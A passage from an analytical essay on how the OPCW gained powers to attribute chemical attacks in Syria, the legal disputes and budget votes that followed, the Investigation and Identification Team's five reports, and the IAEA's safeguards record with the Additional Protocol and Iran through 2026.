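Most of the 25 paragraphs in the decision (C-SS-4/DEC.3) condemn particular attacks, praise the Secretariat or ask for further proposals. The new powers come from paragraphs 10 and 20.

Under paragraph 10, the Secretariat must "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by identifying and reporting all information that might be relevant to the weapons' origin. Under the Convention's rules for investigating alleged use, inspectors were already expected to establish, if possible, where a weapon had come from. Identifying perpetrators goes further, because even if a laboratory can match a sample of sarin to a particular stockpile, the match does not establish who dropped the bomb.

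The paragraph covers only Syria, and only cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. The decision excludes cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported. The Secretariat must report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". Under paragraph 12, it must also preserve its information and pass it to a separate UN body that prepares files for criminal trials over Syria.

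In other countries, paragraph 20 lets a government that is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. Paragraph 19 sounds far more ambitious. In it, the members affirm that those responsible should be identified whenever anyone uses chemical weapons on a member's territory, and they speak of "universal attribution of all chemical weapons attacks". But neither the OPCW nor other members can start such an inquiry unless the government concerned asks for help.

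The OPCW decision has no expiry date. Paragraph 24 requires a progress report to every regular session of the Executive Council, but members do not have to renew the mandate, and the decision sets no criteria for when the work in Syria is finished. This protected the investigators from a lapse like the one that ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Russia had been able to end that body by blocking its renewal in the Security Council, but opponents of the OPCW investigation would have to win a vote to stop it.

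The members also left out much that an investigative body needs. They set no standard of proof, gave an accused government no right to see or answer a draft finding, and did not say how the Conference could correct a mistaken report. The Secretariat had to supply any such rules itself.

### The fight over the budget

The opponents' next opportunity was the 2019 budget, which included money for the new work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the draft budget, with 27 members in favour, five against and eight abstaining. That was one vote short of the 28 required. Because the Council and the Conference count votes differently, a group too small to stop the decision in the Conference was able to hold up the funding in the Council.

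The budget then went to the Conference in November. Russia and China proposed that a working group open to all members first review the plans for carrying out the June decision. Iran and Russia proposed amendments to the budget. All of these proposals failed, and the budget passed. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails* (2018), a Reuters report, members usually approved the budget by consensus and had never before faced a vote on it.

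| 2018 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, Conference | Agenda of the special session | 98 | 9 | not given | Passed |
| June, Conference | Five amendments to the British draft | 19–23 | 76–79 | not given | All failed |
| June, Conference | Decision on attribution | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| October, Council | Budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
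| October, Council | Russian alternative on the budget | 6 | 21 | 13 | Failed |
| November, Conference | Russian-Chinese working group | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| November, Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
| November, Conference | Fund for computer systems to support the June decision | 94 | 26 | 23 | Passed |

The first three rows, except for the abstentions on the decision itself, come from the OPCW session report, and the rest comes from McLeish. The table shows that the number of determined opponents hardly changed between June and November. More states voted for the budget than for the decision, so some governments that had not voted for the new task were willing to fund the organization with the task included.

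Russia complained that the budget had grown by four million euros to pay for attribution. The OPCW planned to raise about 1.3 million more for the work in 2019 through voluntary contributions, so governments that supported the team could pay extra for it.

The quarrel also affected the conference that reviewed the whole Convention at the end of November. The conference ended without an agreed final report. France then issued a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia issued another on behalf of 26. McLeish describes a quiet third group, whose members either had no strong view on attribution or saw no way to bring the other two groups together.

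### The Investigation and Identification Team

The Secretariat carried out paragraph 10 by creating the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. The team belongs to the Secretariat and reports directly to the Director-General, by then the Spanish diplomat Fernando Arias. The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) explained the team's methods to the member states. The team's staff and supporting experts came from 13 countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The 13 included South Africa, which had voted against the decision.

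By then the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed at least 39 incidents in Syria in which chemical weapons were used or probably used. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had assigned responsibility for six of these. The team chose nine of the others to investigate first, including the attack on Douma in April 2018. In choosing them, it considered the number of casualties, the information the Fact-Finding Mission had already gathered and the chance of finding more.

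The investigators planned to look for markings on munitions, the flight paths of aircraft, and chemical markers that could link a sample to its source. They would also consider explanations from Syria and others. They would name a person or organization only if they had "reasonable grounds to suspect" direct or indirect involvement. This standard is well below the proof that a criminal court needs to convict.

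The Secretariat described the team's scope a little more broadly than the members had. Under the decision, the team may take up cases on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism "has not issued a report". The Secretariat described these as cases in which the mechanism "has not reached a conclusion on attribution", which also covers incidents on which the mechanism had reported without naming anyone. Paragraph 10 mentions only perpetrators, whereas the Secretariat included anyone "directly or indirectly involved".

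Both readings are defensible. A report that assigned no blame leaves the question open, and in paragraph 19 the members had said that the staff should also identify organizers and sponsors. But the Secretariat circulated its note to the members for information, and they did not vote on these differences. So even after the members had made an explicit decision, the staff settled part of the mandate's scope by interpreting it.

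### The objection that this was an amendment

Georgy Kalamanov, the head of Russia's delegation, argued that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame and that the Conference could not create one by voting. He said the members would have to amend the Convention under Article XV (Kalamanov, *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision*, 2018). India's delegation agreed. It called paragraphs 10 and 20 of the draft decision "tantamount to an amendment" because the Convention's general scheme did not foresee such a role for the Secretariat (Embassy of India in the Netherlands, *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK*, 2018). Ecuador thought any decision that might imply an amendment needed consensus.

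Under Article XV, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so any one of the 24 opponents could have stopped the proposal had it been an amendment. The sponsors therefore had an obvious motive to avoid Article XV, but that does not show that they were required to use it. The objection holds only if Article VIII did not already allow the members to give the Secretariat this task.

The sponsors relied mainly on three of its paragraphs:

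- Under paragraph 19, the Conference may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises.
- Under paragraph 20, the Conference oversees the Convention's implementation, acts to promote its object and purpose, and reviews compliance.
- Under paragraph 37, the Secretariat carries out verification and any other functions "delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council".

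The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons, and the Conference cannot review whether a member has obeyed that ban without a way to learn whether the member used them. The Conference may delegate functions to the Secretariat, so it may have the Secretariat investigate. This argument rests on one inference, that reviewing compliance includes finding out who broke the rule, and on an express power to delegate.

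### How far implied powers extend

The inference is a modest use of the doctrine of implied powers. Orakhelashvili discusses several advisory opinions in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied that doctrine or set its limits. In 1954 the Court accepted that the UN General Assembly could create a tribunal for staff disputes, because such disputes were inevitable and the UN needed a way to settle them. The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping missions, but in *Certain Expenses* (1962) the Court treated their cost as a proper expense of the UN because they served purposes that the Charter sets out.

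In 1996, the Court declined to tell the World Health Organization whether the use of nuclear weapons was legal, because the question fell outside the field that states had given to the health agency. It also held that following the correct voting procedure does not make a decision lawful if the decision exceeds the organization's powers. The 82 votes therefore do not prove that the OPCW's decision was lawful.

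Orakhelashvili infers from these cases that an organ may do something its treaty does not mention, provided the treaty expressly assigns it that kind of activity. He concludes that attribution fails this test because the OPCW verifies whether states possess chemical weapons, whereas attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict.

This misdescribes the Convention, which bans use as well as possession. Investigations under Article IX already cover a member state's use of chemical weapons, so the drafters foresaw findings about a government's conduct in war. The 1996 opinion also supports the sponsors' case here, because the use of chemical weapons is central to the field that states gave to the OPCW.

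Orakhelashvili also argues that the OPCW had never before thought attribution essential, even after the use of chemical weapons in Iraq in the early 1990s. But the OPCW did not exist until 1997. A better argument from practice would begin in 2015, when governments that wanted to identify attackers in Syria went to the Security Council and recognized that the Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to do so. That suggests they did not think the task was already part of the OPCW's work, but it does not show that the OPCW's members were unable to assign it.

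### Whether the Secretariat could receive the task

Orakhelashvili's argument about the division of work inside the OPCW is more careful. He allows that the Conference could arguably have set up its own attribution body, since it may create subsidiary organs. But in his view the Secretariat has only preparatory, assisting and advisory functions. He cites paragraph 40 of Article VIII, which requires the Secretariat to bring unresolved doubts about a state's compliance to the Executive Council. The June decision, he says, sends those doubts back to the Secretariat and upsets the balance between the organs.

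He quotes the delegation clause in paragraph 37 but never explains why it does not cover this case. Paragraph 10 of the decision does not bypass the Executive Council either, because the Secretariat has to report to it. In paragraph 11, the members noted that the Council can consider cases of non-compliance and take the most serious ones to the UN. The decision gives the Secretariat more influence over what the Council hears but leaves the Council's powers intact.

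The objectors could have made a better argument from the Convention's existing procedures. A challenge inspection under Article IX requires a member's request, and the Executive Council can stop it. Paragraph 10 has neither safeguard. One could reasonably argue that drafters who negotiated such detailed conditions did not intend a general power over "any questions" to let a majority bypass them. India came close to this argument when it insisted that allegations of use should follow the procedures embedded in the Convention.

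The sponsors could answer that the members had already accepted investigations outside Article IX by working with the Fact-Finding Mission for years, and that none of the provisions cited in the dispute makes Article IX the only route. This seems to be the closest of the legal questions. The delegation clause gives the sponsors the stronger position, but a court could disagree.

### The Security Council and the difference between facts and guilt

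Kalamanov's other main claim was that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that authority. Orakhelashvili also thinks the decision was unlawful, but he accepts that finding out who is liable is not enforcement and does not belong to the Security Council alone. The Convention also expects the OPCW to consider cases of non-compliance before it refers grave ones to the UN, so the OPCW must be able to form a view without the Security Council's permission.

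The Security Council, unlike the Conference, could require Syria to admit investigators, and it relied on that power when it created the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The Conference could give the Secretariat a new task but no comparable right of entry. For this reason, Orakhelashvili doubts that the arrangement could work. That doubt is about effectiveness and does not make the decision unlawful.

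Syria objected that a technical organization had acquired the authority to conduct "penal and legal investigations". This was one of eight reasons its ambassador listed in Al-Sabbagh (2018), *Explanation of Vote*, several of which were accusations about the sponsors' motives. India raised a similar concern about fairness, saying that the investigator would also act as judge. Üzümcü had described a narrower role, in which the OPCW would pass technical findings to the Security Council and the Executive Council to act on.

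The team finds facts, and the political organs decide what follows. It cannot punish anyone or suspend a member's rights. But its findings include whether a government is responsible, which requires legal judgement as well as chemistry. If investigators conclude that a pilot dropped chlorine, they must still decide whether his act counts as the state's. In its note, the OPCW promised to use "generally recognised approaches for imputing conduct", which are legal rules. Once the team has named an air force, the Executive Council has little left to decide except how to respond.

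India's warning is therefore partly valid as a criticism of how the members designed the task. They in effect asked the staff to accuse a government, and left the staff to decide what protections that government would get. The Convention does not clearly forbid this, but the fairness of the arrangement depends heavily on how the Director-General and the team do the work.

### What the decision costs a state that voted against it

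Kalamanov also complained that the decision created new obligations which states had not accepted when they signed. Paragraph 10 is addressed to the Secretariat, but it also affects members' obligations, because Article VII of the Convention requires them to cooperate with the OPCW "in the exercise of all its functions". In its note, the Secretariat cites this clause as a binding duty to help the team and says that the team expects information and access from every member.

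The wording of the duty to cooperate with the OPCW has not changed since 1993, but the duty expands whenever the members give the OPCW another function. On this reading, an outvoted government must cooperate with investigators whose mandate it opposed. It must also pay its share of the regular budget, and it can lose its vote if its arrears reach two years' contributions. Russia's complaint therefore has some merit, although the clause that produces this result was in the treaty when Russia joined.

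Orakhelashvili concludes that members owe the team neither cooperation nor money. He acknowledges that the Court's opinion in *Certain Expenses* counts against him, since it held that an action by the wrong organ could still produce valid expenses. He distinguishes the case partly because the General Assembly had approved funds for particular peacekeeping operations, while the OPCW's Conference had in his view given the Secretariat open-ended authority to spend. This contrast is weaker than he suggests, because the Conference voted in November 2018 on a budget that included the new work, as he mentions in a footnote.

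No court has ruled on whether the Conference could assign attribution to the Secretariat, whether Article IX excludes other kinds of investigation, or whether an outvoted member must help pay for attribution. Under Article XIV of the Convention, the Conference or the Executive Council can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes the request. A majority that is content with its decision has little reason to ask, and an objecting state cannot make the request on its own.

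The objectors have not given way. In the *Chinese Delegation's Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), China complained that nobody had yet answered its questions about the team's creation and methods. On 8 October 2025 Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Executive Council that any activity aimed at identifying violators goes beyond the Convention. *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, also includes his argument that the 2018 decision was a violation and in any case concerned only Syria. Paragraph 10 of the decision does concern only Syria, but Tarabrin overlooks paragraph 20, which lets any member ask for help investigating an attack on its own territory.

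Russia's persistent objection has some legal value, because nobody can claim that Russia has come to accept the team by staying silent. But Russia would need two-thirds of the votes cast in the Conference to end the team's mandate.

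## What the new powers achieved and where they were refused

An inspection power can help an agency learn more about a state without changing what the state does, and a state can openly break its obligations without being punished. Each power should therefore be judged separately on whether the agency learned more, whether the state complied, and whether anyone enforced the rules. In Iran and Syria, wars, sanctions and a change of government also shaped what happened, and those effects should not be attributed to the agencies' mandates.

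### What the Additional Protocol tells the IAEA

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol reports more about its nuclear industry, including work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the routine inspection points. The IAEA counted 144 states with a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The other six have nuclear weapons and a different kind of agreement with the agency. By June 2026, after Guinea and Somalia joined, 140 states had both a Protocol and a comprehensive agreement, according to a statement by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna on the safeguards report for 2025.

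Few of the remaining states are joining the Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol at the end of 2024. Over the next year and a half, only one of them, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, brought a Protocol into force.

Many of these states have little for the agency to inspect. The more important holdouts include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, along with Iran, which signed a Protocol but never ratified it. Brazil has long argued that the nuclear-armed states should make progress on disarmament before others accept tighter checks. Argentina, which runs a joint inspectorate with Brazil, has so far made the same choice. Egypt does not want further obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. A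 refusal on such grounds leaves the agency unable to rule out a hidden programme, though it is not evidence of one.

The difference affects what the agency can conclude about a country each year. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states that had both agreements. This finding, called the broader conclusion, covers undeclared as well as declared material. For another 61 states with both agreements, the agency could vouch only for their declared material, which is also the most it will do for a state without a Protocol.

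The agency must evaluate a whole country before it can draw the broader conclusion, so a Protocol alone is not enough. In its report for 2025, the agency again drew the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. Ukraine cooperates with the agency but again did not receive the conclusion, because inspectors could not verify some of its declared material during the war with Russia. They found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern.

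States with very little nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the normal inspection procedures. More than 20 years ago, the Board decided to revise the protocol's standard text, but each state has to accept the new version, and some still have not. The European Union notes that the agency cannot draw any safeguards conclusion about these states.

The Protocol has clearly improved the agency's knowledge of the 75 states whose declarations it is now willing to call complete. These 75 favourable conclusions are weaker evidence that the Protocol catches cheats. Governments choose whether to accept it, and one with a secret programme has the strongest reason to refuse, so the conclusions may be due more to honest governments than to effective inspectors. It is also hard to tell from them whether the Protocol changes a state's behaviour, because most of these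 states probably had no secret programme to give up.

### Iran before the attacks

Iran is a harder test, because it applied the Protocol twice and dropped it twice. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1974. It signed the Protocol in December 2003, after the agency had begun to investigate its secret enrichment work, and applied it provisionally, which means that it followed the Protocol without ratifying it and could stop when it chose. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) dates this first period from December 2003 to February 2006. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in the month that it stopped.

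The Council then passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. They required Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and its heavy-water projects, and imposed sanctions. Iran kept enriching. It accepted temporary limits under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, and stricter ones under the 2015 nuclear deal, which capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent in exchange for sanctions relief. Under that deal, Iran began to apply the Protocol provisionally again in January 2016.

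The second period produced the clearest gain in knowledge. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at places Iran had never declared and found traces of uranium. Under the older agreement alone, the agency would have needed to request special inspections there. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction. The agency therefore had good evidence that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but Iran did not correct them.

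The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol. Since then, according to the IAEA, Iran has sent no updated declarations under the Protocol, and inspectors have had no complementary access anywhere in the country. They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles and tests the machines, because the 1974 agreement does not open such places to routine inspection. The agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

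On 23 February 2021 Iran also stopped following a rule, approved by the Board in 1992, that states must tell the agency about a new nuclear plant when they decide to build it. Iran has since announced plans for several reactors without sending the agency early designs. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not follow the rule.

The agency treats these two refusals differently. It says Iran is breaking its safeguards agreement by ignoring the rule on early designs, because that rule is part of the agreement's Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran is acting against resolutions of the Security Council and the Board by not applying the Protocol, but it has not broken the Protocol itself, because it never ratified it. Iran could end its provisional commitment to the Protocol without leaving any treaty.

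In Iran, the older bookkeeping checks on correctness kept working well for four years after the checks on completeness had largely stopped. Inspectors still measured the uranium at declared plants and had detailed results until the eve of the first attacks. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms themselves, so the estimate for the most highly enriched material relied very little on extrapolation.

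On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, gave the Board a full assessment of the undeclared sites. In response, the Board found on 12 June that Iran's failure to cooperate over them since 2019 was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It added that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, and called Iranian cooperation "essential and urgent", the same words it had used against North Korea in 1993. It did not yet report Iran to the Security Council.

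### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Its attacks lasted until 24 June and hit several nuclear facilities, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

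In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. On 20 November the Board passed a new resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. By February 2026 Iran was arguing that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency once more stopped its work in Iran.

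Since then inspectors have seen almost nothing except the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in early June and again in September 2026. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The bombing of June 2025 did not touch 13 of them, and only three of these are at Bushehr, so damage from that bombing cannot explain why the other ten stayed closed. The IAEA lists what it cannot verify:

- the size and whereabouts of the uranium stockpile
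- whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium
- whether it has stopped reprocessing and work on heavy water
- how many centrifuges it has

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know exactly where it is. The agency had planned to inspect the plant in June 2025 but cancelled the visit. Iran later reported that the plant had also been attacked, which the agency cannot confirm without knowing the exact location.

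Satellite images fill a small part of the gap. Early in 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to go in and measure the material, and Iran refused. The agency believes one site still holds more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By the agency's yardstick, the whole stock of 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

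The agency may also know somewhat more than it publishes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complains that the agency's reports only list the declared sites affected by the attacks, although public information shows how badly each was damaged. The group wants the Board to order fuller reports, which would help outsiders but would not locate the uranium.

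In November 2026 the agency was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to its latest report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. After some 17 months, nobody outside Iran can show where the material is, but the agency has not found that Iran diverted it. Grossi suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, had already said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report on Grossi's statement to the Board.

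The Board took 15 months to carry its finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article from ABP Live, lists three postponements, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. In June 2026, the Board demanded a full account of the uranium and warned that it might act, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The resolution passed by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed. Reuters expected little to follow, since Russia and China can veto any measure in the Council.

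In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran, although Russia and China do not recognize the result. That procedure came from the deal, not from the IAEA's mandate.

The two governments that bombed Iran's nuclear plants acted on their own decision, not to enforce the agency's rules on its behalf, and Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October 2026 he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. If enrichment has stopped, it is probably because the bombs wrecked the machines. The attacks also interrupted the measurements used to track the uranium, and Iran's refusals have kept inspectors from resuming them. The agency now knows less about Iran's declared material than it did when it had only the 1974 agreement.

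### The five reports on chemical attacks in Syria

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team had issued five reports covering seven attacks by the end of 2026. The team named the Syrian air force in six of the attacks and the Islamic State group in the other.

| Report | Attack | Party named | Weapon and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force | Sarin bombs on two days and a chlorine cylinder dropped on a hospital; at least 106 people affected |
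| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine; at least 12 affected |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine; 43 killed |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State | Sulphur mustard fired by artillery; 11 affected |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force | Chlorine; 35 named people injured and dozens more affected |

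The findings are specific. The first report identifies the type of aircraft used in the attack on 30 March 2017, its brigade, the airbase it left and the model of bomb, in a passage reproduced by Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab politics. In the Saraqib case, the team concluded that a military helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine and that the gas had spread over a large area, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

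The investigation of Kafr Zeita shows how the team reaches such a conclusion. The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), sets out four possible explanations: an aircraft dropped the chlorine; someone released it from the ground; someone released a chemical and then planted a cylinder from an earlier attack to incriminate the government; or the incident was faked, with an empty cylinder and people acting as patients. Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad had denied all use of chemical weapons and argued that attacking an open valley with them would have been militarily pointless.

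The team then looked for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. Laboratories tested its corrosion, paint and brass valve for changes that chlorine causes, partly to check whether somebody had staged the scene. Specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to work out how the cylinder could have come to rest where it did. Investigators verified where and when videos had been filmed, and considered 53 witness statements. The team used nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the incident before. It concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder, and that an army unit called the Tiger Forces had controlled the flight.

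The team says it has "reasonable grounds to believe" each of its conclusions, meaning that a sufficient and reliable body of information supports it. It says other international fact-finding bodies use the same standard. In 2019 the OPCW wrote of reasonable grounds "to suspect", which sounds weaker. The team says it can neither assign criminal responsibility nor make a final finding that a state broke the Convention. The name of the Tiger Forces' commander is blacked out in the published version of the fifth report, so the public learns which unit was responsible but not which officer.

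Assad's government never let the team into the country. Because the team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, it depended on other governments, witnesses and private groups. One of these groups, the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes itself in a statement (SNHR (2026)) as a primary source for all the team's reports. It openly calls for the former government to face justice, so it is fair to ask whether the evidence was biased against that government. The physical tests on the Kafr Zeita cylinder partly address this concern, because the way chlorine corrodes brass does not depend on a witness's politics. The team was also willing to blame an enemy of the government, as its report on Marea shows.

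Delay also hampered the team. It opened the Kafr Zeita case in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack, and some witnesses had trouble remembering details. The team has worked slowly, taking about six and a half years to report on seven attacks. The Fact-Finding Mission had already confirmed at least 39 attacks when the team started.

The mandate still succeeded as a way to establish facts. The team produced four of its five reports without entering Syria, although Orakhelashvili had doubted that such an arrangement could work without a right of entry. The fall of Assad in December 2024 made only a limited difference to the fifth report. A member of the team first entered the country in February 2025, and the new government handed over documents that September, a year and a half into the investigation. Security and logistical problems kept the team from ever reaching Kafr Zeita,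 where it judged that it would have found little after so long.

Without access to the site, inspectors can identify who carried out a chemical attack more easily than they can find hidden uranium. An attack leaves victims, weapon fragments and witnesses, some of whom flee abroad, while enriched uranium stored in a tunnel may leave nothing detectable from outside the site. The success in Syria is therefore a poor guide to what inspectors could learn without access about an activity that causes no immediate harm.

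### What followed for Syria

Trapp sets out what the OPCW's members can do about a state that breaks the Convention. The Executive Council can tell the state to correct the violation by a deadline. If the state does not, the Conference can restrict its rights and privileges. If the damage to the Convention is serious, the Conference can recommend that members take collective measures, and grave cases can go to the UN. The OPCW cannot use or authorize force.

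The members followed this path part of the way. In July 2020, three months after the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote. The OPCW had never before punished a member this way, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty largely symbolic. The Security Council, where Russia could use its veto to protect Assad's government, imposed no penalty.

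Even after the suspension, Assad's government continued to ignore the team's requests, including one in June 2024, and kept weapons it had never declared. The five reports also cannot show whether the prospect of exposure deterred anyone, because the latest attack they cover took place in April 2018, before the members had voted for the mandate and more than a year before the team began work.

Meanwhile the rest of the system appeared to finish its main task in 2023, when the OPCW completed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons worldwide, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. As in nuclear safeguards, however, a state's declaration may be incomplete. Syria listed 26 sites when it joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have played a part in the programme.

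That changed after rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. In February 2025, the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the OPCW unrestricted access. A year after the overthrow, Syria's representative told the Security Council that OPCW teams had made eight trips and visited 23 sites, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. At least two of those sites may be ones that Assad's government should have declared.

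Larger discoveries followed in 2026. In May the OPCW announced it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had confirmed the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. Early in November a team found equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, described this progress to the members that month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the OPCW's work in Syria (2026). Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

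The members restored Syria's rights in two steps. On 28 November 2025 the Conference authorized the Executive Council to review the suspension, according to SANA's report on Qatar's support for Syria. In July 2026 the Council lifted the suspension, citing "a significant change in circumstances", a day after the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Syria now wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures that still apply to it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

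These discoveries followed Assad's defeat in the civil war and should not be counted as a success of the 2018 mandate. His successors had strong reasons to expose what he had hidden, and they also wanted good relations with the West. The OPCW contributed a long list of suspected sites, built up over years of work on Syria's declaration, and the prospect of ending the suspension offered the new government a visible reward for cooperating. The list and the suspension probably made cooperation quicker and better organized once a government wanted it, but they had not persuaded Assad's government to cooperate.

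### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention already had a tool for confronting a suspected violator, the challenge inspection. As far as the public record shows, no government has ever requested one, though governments have made many accusations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba accused the United States of a breach at the Guantánamo Bay naval base, but neither requested an inspection.

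Successive conferences reviewing the Convention have nevertheless told the OPCW's Secretariat to prepare for a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use. The Secretariat was still reporting on its readiness in July 2025 (OPCW (2025)).

The obstacle must arise when governments decide whether to request an inspection, since under the voting rule an accuser with only 11 reliable supporters on the 41-member Executive Council could be confident of getting one. Governments rarely explain why they did not ask, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but several are plausible. The accuser has to set out the basis for its concern, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The accused may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories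 or bases.

In Syria there was also less need for a challenge inspection, because other investigations were under way. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one under Article IX after the attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian targets a week later, on 14 April 2018. It particularly questions their choice of one site. Inspectors might have settled whether that site was part of a weapons programme, which bombing it could not do. But an inspection would not have punished anyone for Douma, which was part of what the allies wanted. Going to the OPCW would also have meant waiting for a report and then for the Executive Council to agree on a response.

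An unused power may still deter states if they believe a government might one day use it. Early in the Convention's life, some officials and analysts warned that this belief would fade unless a government made a request soon. There is no good way to measure whether it has. The investigations in Syria, however, went ahead under arrangements that did not require any government to make an Article IX request.

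## Who controlled the expansions and the inspectors

In Syria, the OPCW's investigators choose their own cases without waiting for one government to formally accuse another. People who fear mission creep suspect that international officials had this kind of initiative all along, and that the IAEA and the OPCW grew because their staff wanted them to. Political scientists have two main explanations of how international organizations behave, and only one gives this suspicion much support.

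### Two explanations of why agencies grow

In principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, a principal (such as a firm's owner) gives a task to an agent (such as an employee) and keeps the right to change the instructions or dismiss the agent. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, applies this theory to weapons inspectors. He insists that the principal must be able to take the authority back, since otherwise it has abdicated. He also points out that the principal of an international agency is almost always its member governments together, and they can give orders only by reaching a decision under their voting rule. *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, lists controls that governments try to build in from the start, such as vetoes, oversight meetings and control over funding.

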